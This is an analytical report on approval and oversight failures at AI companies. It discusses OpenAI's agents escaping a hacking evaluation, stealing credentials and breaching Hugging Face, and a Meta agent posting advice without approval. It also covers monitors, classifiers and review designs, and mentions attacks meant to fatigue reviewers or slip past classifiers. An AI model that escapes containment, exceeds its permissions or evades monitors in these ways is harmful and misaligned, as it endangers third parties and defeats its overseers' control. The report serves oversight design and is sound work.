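An invented example shows how far the decision can be excused in hindsight. Suppose a company's hacking tests produce 1,000 alerts, of which 10 point to a serious escape. Agents send each other unplanned messages in 9 of the 10 serious cases and in 50 of the 990 harmless ones. If a responder finds such messages, the chance that the case is serious is 9 in 59, or about 15%, so she would be right to think the alert is probably harmless.

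Even so, she should pause the run if a serious escape would cause more than about 6.5 times as much harm as a pause, because a 15% chance of the larger harm would then outweigh the certain harm of pausing. A break-in at another company is surely more than 6.5 times as bad as losing a day of testing. Hindsight could therefore excuse the June staff for believing the run was safe, but it is a weaker excuse for not pausing it.

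Staff might resist such a rule because 50 of the 59 pauses would be unnecessary, and the responder would have to explain each one to a colleague whose test she had interrupted. A pause is harder to justify during a hacking test, because suspicious network activity may look like a sign that the test is working. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received or how many they correctly dismissed, so nobody outside the company can replace the invented figures with real ones.

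### Missing safeguards as a rival explanation

Some people put more weight on technical safeguards than on staff decisions. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI argues in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that companies often run models internally without the safeguards they use for customers. He calls this "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but does not name any of them.

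OpenAI's tests partly support him. The company replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. That would have given a responder enough time to stop the run before the breach.

The replay tested only whether an alert would have gone out. On 27 June, an alert did go out, people investigated it, and the run continued. Better monitoring would have given staff earlier and clearer evidence, but someone would still have had to decide that the evidence was serious enough. OpenAI also designed the replay after it knew what had happened, and a monitor may do worse on an escape its developers haven't seen.

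### What remains unknown about the staff decisions

The argument about absent supervisors also depends on the staff having checked less carefully because they didn't expect to justify their decision. Nobody has published evidence for or against this. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised OpenAI's report for containing essentially no reasoning from employees. We know what the on-call staff advised, but not why, or whether they expected anyone to ask.

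The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), does not fill this gap. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, but they studied the agents' behaviour and covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the observation in May.

OpenAI wrote in August that it was separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training and evaluation. It does not appear to have published the results. It has announced changes, including rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, and software to end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert. These plans show which weaknesses OpenAI thought worth fixing, but they don't explain why staff made the choice they did in June.

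Based on what is public, the people who decided on the July restart seem to have lacked an important piece of information. The June decision seems to have followed a real investigation but been too lenient. Neither looks much like rubber-stamping, though the restart might if it turned out that someone had approved it without asking what had gone wrong before.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in and related incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the agents' escape, that it failed to follow its own internal policies, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. No court has tested these allegations.

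The phrase "ignored or missed" leaves unclear whether people knew about a warning and chose to carry on, or missed it, perhaps because they were careless, overworked or uninformed. That distinction matters here, but the state can win its case without settling it, because it mainly has to show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and its assurances misleading.

The complaint also blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If true, this could help explain why warnings failed to reach leaders. But nothing made public so far connects such discouragement to the staff who saw the signs in May and June, and a busy team can forget to pass on a warning even when no one has discouraged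 it.

In a statement to CBS News, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He described the company's effort to understand the incidents as extensive and transparent (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state disputes this and accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

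California also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, while the state points to an agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account. The most useful documents for judging diligence would be the on-call notes of 27 June and any messages about the restart. They could show what the staff checked, whom they told and whether anyone challenged them. If the parties settle before trial, the public may never see these documents.

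### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 but later confirmed it.

The board had the authority to approve the test, but nobody asked it to. The case is therefore not evidence of how carefully the board's members reviewed what they did see. It is unclear why Microsoft skipped the board. Someone may have decided to avoid it, or may have thought that a small test did not count as a release.

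OpenAI's directors also seem to have been poorly informed. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), one of them learned of the India test from an employee after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it.

Hagey also reports that in late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contested features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

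Toner's request is a small example of useful accountability because she asked for evidence of the process without waiting to see whether the features caused harm. If she had accepted the assurance, the directors would have kept believing in two approvals that did not exist.

The reason the assurance was wrong is less clear. Altman may have misled the directors, or he may have confused a favourable discussion with a formal approval. Toner later voted to dismiss him, so her recollection comes from one side of a bitter dispute. Either way, the error concerned whether approvals existed, so it does not show how much effort the safety board put into reviewing the feature it did approve.

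### Automated risk reviews at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in May 2025. These reviews cover dangers such as privacy violations and harm to minors. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision from an AI system rather than a human reviewer. Meta said that it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complex issues.

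Most of these products are not AI models, so the plan is relevant to AI safety approvals partly by analogy. It also concerns absent reviewers more than absent supervisors. When software makes the decision, there is no reviewer who could become less careful, but someone must still be accountable for the result. That might be the product team, which wants to launch and also supplies the answers the software relies on.

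Automating some approvals could still catch more harmful changes than having people review every change, if it gives reviewers more time for the rest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 product changes are harmful, and overworked reviewers who check all 1,000 catch half of them, or 10. If software instead clears 900 changes and sends the other 100 to the reviewers, suppose they read more closely and catch 80% of the harmful ones. They would catch 12 if 15 of the 20 harmful changes are among those 100, but only about 6 if 8 are.

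The quality of the reviews depends mainly on how well the software sorts changes by risk. To check the sorting, Meta would need to plant harmful changes among those the software treats as low-risk. A high share of automated decisions does not by itself show that the reviews have become worse.

### Meta's agent and the post nobody approved

In 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum before its user could approve it, according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, which summarises reports by The Information and The Verge. The user, a software engineer, had asked the in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted there. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest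 severity rating.

The engineer who had used the agent was the obvious person to check its answer, but the agent posted it before she could. The employee who followed the advice could still have checked it, and Meta's spokesperson emphasised this, saying that the agent had only answered a question and that other checks by the employee would have prevented the incident. He added that no user data was mishandled.

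According to Meta, the employee knew that the answer came from a bot, because a disclaimer said so and the employee's own reply showed it. The employee may have trusted the bot carelessly, or may have assumed that the engineer who used the agent had looked at the answer before it appeared. In experiments, second inspectors sometimes check less because they assume that the first inspector has already checked, but in this case there had been no first inspection.

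Meta's explanation also partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The spokesperson attributed the failure to the person who acted last, although the agent should not have posted without approval. The idea doesn't fit completely because the employee could have refused to follow the advice and could probably have asked someone to confirm it. Landymore does not report whether a supervisor was present or would have asked about the change afterwards.

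### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

The cases so far concern single decisions, but David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, criticized how the company works more broadly. He was its Safety Transparency Lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. In his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches.

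In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He criticised its reliance on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wanted AI companies to hire safety experts from other fields, and wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety.

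In a statement reported by The Indian Express, OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. It said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

The reply has some support, since Gioino reports that OpenAI had paused training twice within three months. But both pauses came after agents had escaped, which is close to the reactive approach Robinson criticised. A company can stop training after a serious failure and still give people too little time to prevent one.

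Robinson's experience makes him a valuable witness to how OpenAI prepared its launches, though people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. In a response quoted by Mowshowitz, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the criticism substantive and agreed with Robinson's central point that AI safety had not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields.

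If Robinson is right, haste is another rival explanation for weak approvals, and it would apply whether or not a supervisor was present.

Robinson also wants layers of protection, so that an occasional human error doesn't lead to disaster. On 27 June, one lenient judgement, whatever the reason for it, let the run continue, and no other safeguard stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. With enough independent protection, OpenAI would have depended less on how carefully the on-call staff had looked.

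### Public failures as evidence

At OpenAI, some staff knew about the message board for more than a week while the leaders handling the incident did not. Microsoft tested a model without a required approval. These cases show that it is false to assume, when designing a company's procedures, that warnings always reach the right people or that everyone always asks for approval.

These cases are much weaker evidence about how often reviewers become careless when a supervisor is absent, because all of them became public through something going wrong or somebody complaining. If the engineer in the Friday night case spends an hour on the log, correctly finds that the alert is false and lets the run continue, there is nothing to report. If she finds a real danger and stops the run, the public probably won't hear about that either.

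Public failures alone can't show whether approvals fail more often when the accountable supervisor is absent or uninformed, because nobody has counted the approvals that went well. Suppose the supervisor was absent or uninformed in 6 of 10 public failures. If supervisors are absent or uninformed in 60% of all approvals, those approvals are no more likely to fail than the rest. If they are absent or uninformed in only 20%, those approvals are six times as likely to fail.

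Investigators also look harder for missing supervisors after a failure, and in a large company they will nearly always find some leader who was unaware of something important. After a successful launch, nobody goes through the messages to find out which executives had not read the risk file. Companies also choose which successes to publish, such as OpenAI's quick response to an alert in September.

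Even if reviews failed much more often without an informed supervisor, that would not prove that reviewers had tried less hard, because supervisors may be uninformed mostly about new kinds of problems that nobody yet knows how to recognise.

The 80 or more incidents that OpenAI disclosed to California could support a better comparison. For each one, the company could record who was on call, what they knew, whether they expected a supervisor to ask about their decision, and how long the activity continued. It would also need the same information for a random sample of alerts that staff dismissed and that led to no harm. Researchers could then at least check whether failures were more common when staff did not expect to have to explain their decisions.

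## Review designs that keep approvals careful without a supervisor present

A company can't have an accountable supervisor available for every alert and permission prompt, but it can decide in advance which decisions need a person, what happens when nobody answers, who takes over, and who checks the decision later. Few experiments have tested such designs on AI approvals, so much of the evidence for them comes from other kinds of work, especially a study of pollution auditors in India.

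### When nobody answers

A rule that sets in advance whether silence counts as approval or refusal works even if every reviewer is asleep.

OpenAI's August 2026 rules deal with slow answers and missing answers separately. Under the half-hour rule for slow answers, staff must pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. According to OpenAI's incident report, the monitoring system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and they can end the experiment themselves.

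The half-hour rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, the responders traced their alert to real misbehaviour by the agents but advised that the evaluation could go on. Under the new rule, the same finding should lead to a pause.

The 30-minute rule still depends on someone answering the alert. OpenAI was working on software that would terminate an evaluation if the staff it paged did not respond "within a short period of time", but in August this was only a plan. The report mentions evaluations but not training runs, so a training run might continue if nobody answers an alert.

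OpenAI's timeline for 19 July gives an idea of what a quick stop could be worth.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |

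A stop at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents reached the secrets. But staff connected the alert to the evaluation only later, and software can't stop a run if nobody knows which run caused the alert. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations by type of agent or task, which should help. The 30-minute rule may not have applied either, because OpenAI describes it as covering alerts from the system that monitors the models' reasoning, and this alert came from a different tool.

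### The cost of false alarms

Stopping a run whenever nobody answers an alert will interrupt many harmless runs. If a company receives 200 severe alerts a year, 2 of which are real, and one in ten goes unanswered, it will stop runs 20 times a year, at least 18 of them for false alarms.

| | Continues on silence | Stops on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered alerts | 20 | 20 |
| Runs stopped | 0 | 20 |
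| Real dangers that continue, on average | 0.2 | 0 |

The company stops 20 runs to prevent 0.2 escapes, or 100 runs per escape. Stopping is the better default if an escape does more than 100 times as much harm as a stop. The share of alerts that go unanswered doesn't affect this comparison, because a higher share would add stops and prevented escapes in the same proportion. The number of runs stopped per escape depends on the share of alerts that are real. If one in ten of a better monitor's alerts were real, the company would stop only 10 runs for each escape it prevented.

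Some activities are safer to stop than others. A training run that saves its progress regularly can resume from the last save, so the company mainly loses some hours of chip time. But automatically stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could do damage, so the default has to bring the work to a safe state first.

Coding agents usually wait at a permission prompt until someone answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This seems reasonable for renaming a file, since the user can undo it the next morning, but it would be a bad default for sending an email.

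Stopping work when a reviewer doesn't respond gives her a reason to respond, but not to read what she is reviewing. If the Friday engineer will lose a weekend of computing unless she declares the alert false, she can declare it false without opening the log. The company could require her to cite the log lines that explain the alert, so that someone can check her ruling on Monday.

Frequent false alarms may lead staff to make the monitor less sensitive so that they can sleep. Whoever owns the runs that the monitor interrupts should not control its settings.

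### A named approver and a named deputy

Naming one approver addresses diffusion of responsibility. If the procedure names Priya instead of a forty-member channel, she knows that no one else will read the log if she doesn't.

The support comes from the experiments on shared responsibility. None of them tested deputies, so the case for having one rests mostly on reasoning.

A deputy helps only if the duty passes from one person to the other. If the system alerts Priya and her deputy Omar at the same time, they face a volunteer's dilemma, and each may go back to sleep expecting the other to respond. It would be better to alert Priya first. If she does not accept the case within ten minutes, the system notifies her that it is no longer hers and assigns it to Omar. If he doesn't accept it either, the run stops.

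Suppose Priya and Omar each answer 90% of the time. Of 200 alerts a year, 20 would reach Omar and only 2 would reach the default. In practice, more would reach the default because Priya and Omar may be unavailable at the same time, for example at a company party. The handover also takes time, so under a 30-minute limit that starts with the alert, Omar would have only about 20 minutes to read the log.

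Naming a reviewer doesn't give her the power or knowledge to refuse. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* argues that boards should ask whether the named person can overrule the machine when it matters. It cites a case in which radiologists overrode an AI tool on about 2% of more than 32,000 medical scans and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those overrides. The article is an opinion piece, and its figures don't include how many of the tool's mistakes the radiologists accepted.

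A deputy is especially likely to lack authority in practice. Omar may have the formal right to stop a run but believe that Priya would be furious if he used it. Before she leaves, she could tell him that she will ask how he reached his decisions, whether he stops a run or lets it continue.

### Reviewers who do not depend on the people they review

A careful deputy may still approve a dangerous launch if his bonus depends on it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating roles so that nobody oversees an AI system if they would benefit from its approval. The main experiment on changing whom reviewers answer to was about factory pollution, so it applies to AI approvals only by analogy.

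In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But an audit often cost less than measuring the pollution, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the readings.

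Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the state's pollution regulator. The sample was 473 plants, about half of which they assigned at random to a scheme with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
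- An independent agency repeated some of each auditor's readings during unannounced visits. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat visit was 20%.
- From the start of the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the readings were.

The researchers also ordered repeat readings at some of the other plants for comparison. Under the ordinary arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention. Under the new scheme, the share of false reports was 23 percentage points (80%) lower.

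The plants then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. These plants risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit.

Some auditors worked for plants in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new scheme. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

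The scheme also had no supervisor beside the auditors while they took readings. The repeat visits usually came within a couple of weeks. This supports the idea that people can be answerable for their work without being watched.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. A company that copied only the repeat checks could not count on an 80% improvement.

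A similar scheme for AI approvals would probably achieve less for other reasons too. The ordinary auditors often invented or adjusted numbers to please a client, whereas a tired engineer who skims a log is not lying to anyone. Repeating a reading also gives a fairly objective answer, but a second safety reviewer might overlook the same danger as the first and wrongly confirm that the approval was careful.

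An AI company could still draw the reviewer for each launch at random from a group outside the product team, have someone other than that team's head set the reviewer's pay, and have another group repeat a fifth of the reviews. The reviewers would still not be fully independent if everyone involved owned shares in the company. Outside reviewers could solve that problem, but if the developer chose and paid them, they would be in the same position as Gujarat's ordinary auditors.

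Random assignment could also give a file on hacking risks to a biology expert. The company would have to draw from people who can judge the case, and for some dangers it may employ only two or three of them, all of whom know the team they are reviewing.

### Random audits

The repeat readings in Gujarat were random audits, in which someone re-examines a sample of finished work. Such audits of AI approvals would keep reviewers expecting to be asked about their decisions, as the weekly questions from Leo's supervisor do.

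Audits are much less useful for finding missed dangers when dangers are rare. In Gujarat, 100 repeat checks on ordinary audits would have exposed about 29 false reports. Ruth, the careful reviewer of 1,000 permission requests, missed one unsafe request, and an auditor who rechecked 20% of her approvals would have an 80% chance of missing it too. If the audit found nothing, the company would learn very little about how many dangers she misses.

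The company could audit a larger share of the approvals that could do the most harm. It should also recheck some refusals, because a reviewer who expects questions only about approvals can avoid being questioned by refusing everything.

If an auditor checks only that the form is complete and signed, reviewers have a reason to complete the form but not to review carefully. In Gujarat, the regulator's review of the audits it received was mostly a formality, and everyone in the industry seems to have known this.

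### Seeded faults

Planting known faults solves the problem that real ones are rare. Airport screening software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images, so screeners see threats more often than they would from real passengers alone. This should weaken the habit of answering "nothing there". Screeners also know that every planted threat they miss will be discovered.

In the reading model, that certainty makes a small penalty effective. Suppose 4% of the requests in a queue are planted, careful reading catches 80% of them, and a reviewer would do 40 minutes of extra work to keep a miss off her record. Even if she doesn't care about real dangers, reading a request carefully is then worth 0.04 × 0.8 × 40, or 1.28 minutes of her time, and it takes only one minute.

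The bursts of frequent targets in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiments partly support planting faults for reviewers to find. Those bursts also produced more false alarms, so a company that plants faults should track how many safe requests its reviewers refuse.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors to test people who oversee AI agents. They suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may focus on recognising the planted errors. If these all come from the same template, a reviewer can catch every one and still miss real errors.

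Planted faults are also harder to use for alerts than for permission prompts. A prompt can display a dangerous command that never runs, as in Anthropic's tester study, but a planted alert could lead someone to stop a valuable run unnecessarily. Worse, staff who have been through many drills may mistake a real alert for another drill and respond slowly. The company could limit this risk by holding few drills and applying the same 30-minute deadline to them as to real alerts.

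### Signatures and written reasons

Moving the signature to the top of an approval form would be an easier change, but the 2012 study behind the idea does not reliably support it. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration before filling in a form than when they signed at the bottom afterward. Larger experiments later failed to reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after outside researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments.

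Tetlock and colleagues' experiment on justifying opinions provides better support for asking reviewers for their reasons before they decide. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. They also suggest prompting overseers at important moments, for example by asking what assumption the approval depends on.

These measures also work against automation bias, since a reviewer can't adopt a recommendation she hasn't seen. But she can paste the same reason into every form, and early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. The measures make more sense for a launch than for commands that a reviewer has to approve dozens of times in an afternoon.

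### Standing rules in Yan's experiment

If reviewers become careless by the fortieth prompt, they could instead decide once, in advance. A standing rule such as "never delete anything" still applies when its author is tired or in a hurry. Yan tested this idea with 113 people who did not work in software.

All participants supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another group decided only the actions that remained after an AI model had let routine ones through. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

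| | Decided every action | Model handled routine actions | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the type and order of the actions, Yan found that the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The standing rules also did worse than the design with the AI model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

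The rules decided few cases in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. So participants were asked to approve 199 of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, and they approved 133 of them.

The rule writers blocked less overreach than the group that decided everything case by case, entirely because they refused prompts less often. If they had refused prompts as often as that group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach. Most of them chose "ask", but that doesn't explain the gap, because "ask" only returns people to case-by-case approval.

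People who chose "ask" may have been more lenient from the start than those who chose "never". That could explain part of the higher approval rate, but it can't explain the lower total of blocked actions, because that total includes actions stopped by a "never" rule. If overreaching actions had gone ahead at the same rate as in the case-by-case group, about 99 of the 245 would have run. Instead, 148 did, only 15 of them automatically under an "allow" rule.

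Something about the design seems to have made people more willing to approve. Perhaps they felt their rules already protected them, or took each prompt as confirmation that the system was working. Yan did not ask for their reasons and says the experiment cannot identify the cause. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so the rule writers apparently did not notice that they were blocking less.

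Chance differences between the groups could also explain the gap. Yan recruited some of the rule writers later, without random assignment, to bring their group closer in size to the others. These late recruits did not create the gap, because it was 25.0 points among the randomly assigned participants alone, but only 16 of those participants had written rules.

The experiment also tested unrequested actions more than dangerous ones. In the case-by-case group, 88% of participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Participants had no real money or data at stake.

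Even so, the results show how a standing rule can fail. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked every overreaching action in that category without stopping anything the tasks required, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Some participants also changed their minds when prompted, and approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said before the session the agent should never take.

A company could therefore avoid offering "ask" as the comfortable middle option for its most dangerous actions. For example, it could forbid agents to change their own network permissions and require a separate procedure for any exception. In Yan's study, however, "never" also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Narrower rules might block fewer necessary actions. For instance, a user could allow messages to one colleague and keep the prompt for everyone else.

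### Automated review of routine actions

Companies can also let an AI model decide routine requests and leave the serious ones to people. This can reduce fatigue because reviewers see fewer requests, and it makes unsafe requests a larger share of those they see.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe. A screening model approves 950 requests, including one unsafe one, and sends the other 50, nine of them unsafe, to a reviewer. If she spends a minute on each and catches 80% of the unsafe ones, each catch takes about seven minutes of reading. If she read all 1,000 requests at the same speed and catch rate, each catch would take 125 minutes. Under the reading model, she would need far less outside pressure to read the 50 requests than to read all 1,000.

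Human review is worth the effort for requests that a classifier flags as suspicious, but hardly worth it for those the classifier has cleared.

Yan's experiment gives weak evidence against this reasoning. The AI model let 8 of the 18 actions run and sent the other 10 to participants, including all 7 that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% among people who decided on all 18 actions, so concentrating their attention did not make them stricter. But each session involved only about two minutes of decisions, which is hardly long enough to tire anyone. A week of prompts would be a better test.

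In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier normally reviews the agent's actions instead of a person. The classifier caught many more dangerous commands than the company's testers did. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. According to Anthropic, the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Requests are hard to judge after this fallback because the user may have been away for an hour and lost track of what the agent was doing. The agent has also just tried several actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous. That makes the fallback a useful warning sign, and a company could send such sessions to a fresh reviewer instead.

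The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier with artificial cases. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Anthropic published these results about its own product, and it warns that the 7% rate does not apply to ordinary use.

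OpenAI has a similar tool for its coding agent Codex that uses another model to review actions needing special permissions. In preliminary tests on records of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it examined, but the tool was not running during the evaluation. An automated reviewer is unreliable protection if staff can leave it off during tests in which agents try to break into systems.

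Several companies have moved towards asking people less often. In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe Microsoft's position that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. OpenAI's web agent Operator has three levels: it asks before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. The report's evidence is mostly about what companies do or recommend, so it does not establish that these levels improve the catch rate.

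An attacker can target how the model sorts actions for review. Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Even without an attack, the model may mistakenly class a dangerous action as routine. No person then sees the action, and the reviewer's record won't show the miss.

A company therefore needs to check a sample of the model's approvals and plant some faults among those cases. It also has to set the threshold for sending requests to human reviewers, and Turan's simulation suggests that the best share to send depends on how many requests the reviewers can handle. Someone has to be accountable for that threshold, because setting it carelessly once could let through more dangerous actions than months of careless approvals by reviewers.

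### What European law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes parts of these designs a legal requirement, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

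Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also monitor each system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it when it entered into force on 27 July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems built into products, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to the industry federation Leaseurope.

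In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that human oversight laws require people to be present without ensuring they are capable of oversight. He writes that a law requiring constant vigilance over a mostly reliable machine gives people a task they cannot reliably perform, then leaves them with the blame.

That seems too harsh on the Act's text. The Act requires competence, authority and the ability to stop the system as well as presence, which answers part of Elish's objection. It is weaker on diligence. Suppose a bank appoints a trained credit officer with full power to overrule its lending model, and she accepts each recommendation after four seconds. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, requires planted faults or makes anyone responsible for asking how she decided. A regulator could still argue that her oversight is not effective, but the duties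 do not yet apply, so no court can have ruled on them.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing and border control. Verifying separately could matter a great deal, since Cymek's second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they could not see a partner's verdict.

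Most approvals at AI companies will fall outside both articles. A coding agent that asks to delete a directory is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so it would probably not cover an internal evaluation like OpenAI's.

Negligence law could go further by holding a company liable if it puts a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the task for human attention, as Htin proposes. The company would then have to answer, along with the person who clicked "allow", for an approval that nobody had a good reason to read. The proposal builds on a formula from American courts, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose planted faults would cost a company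 $50,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $20 million accident from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is $200,000 a year, so omitting the planted faults would be negligent.
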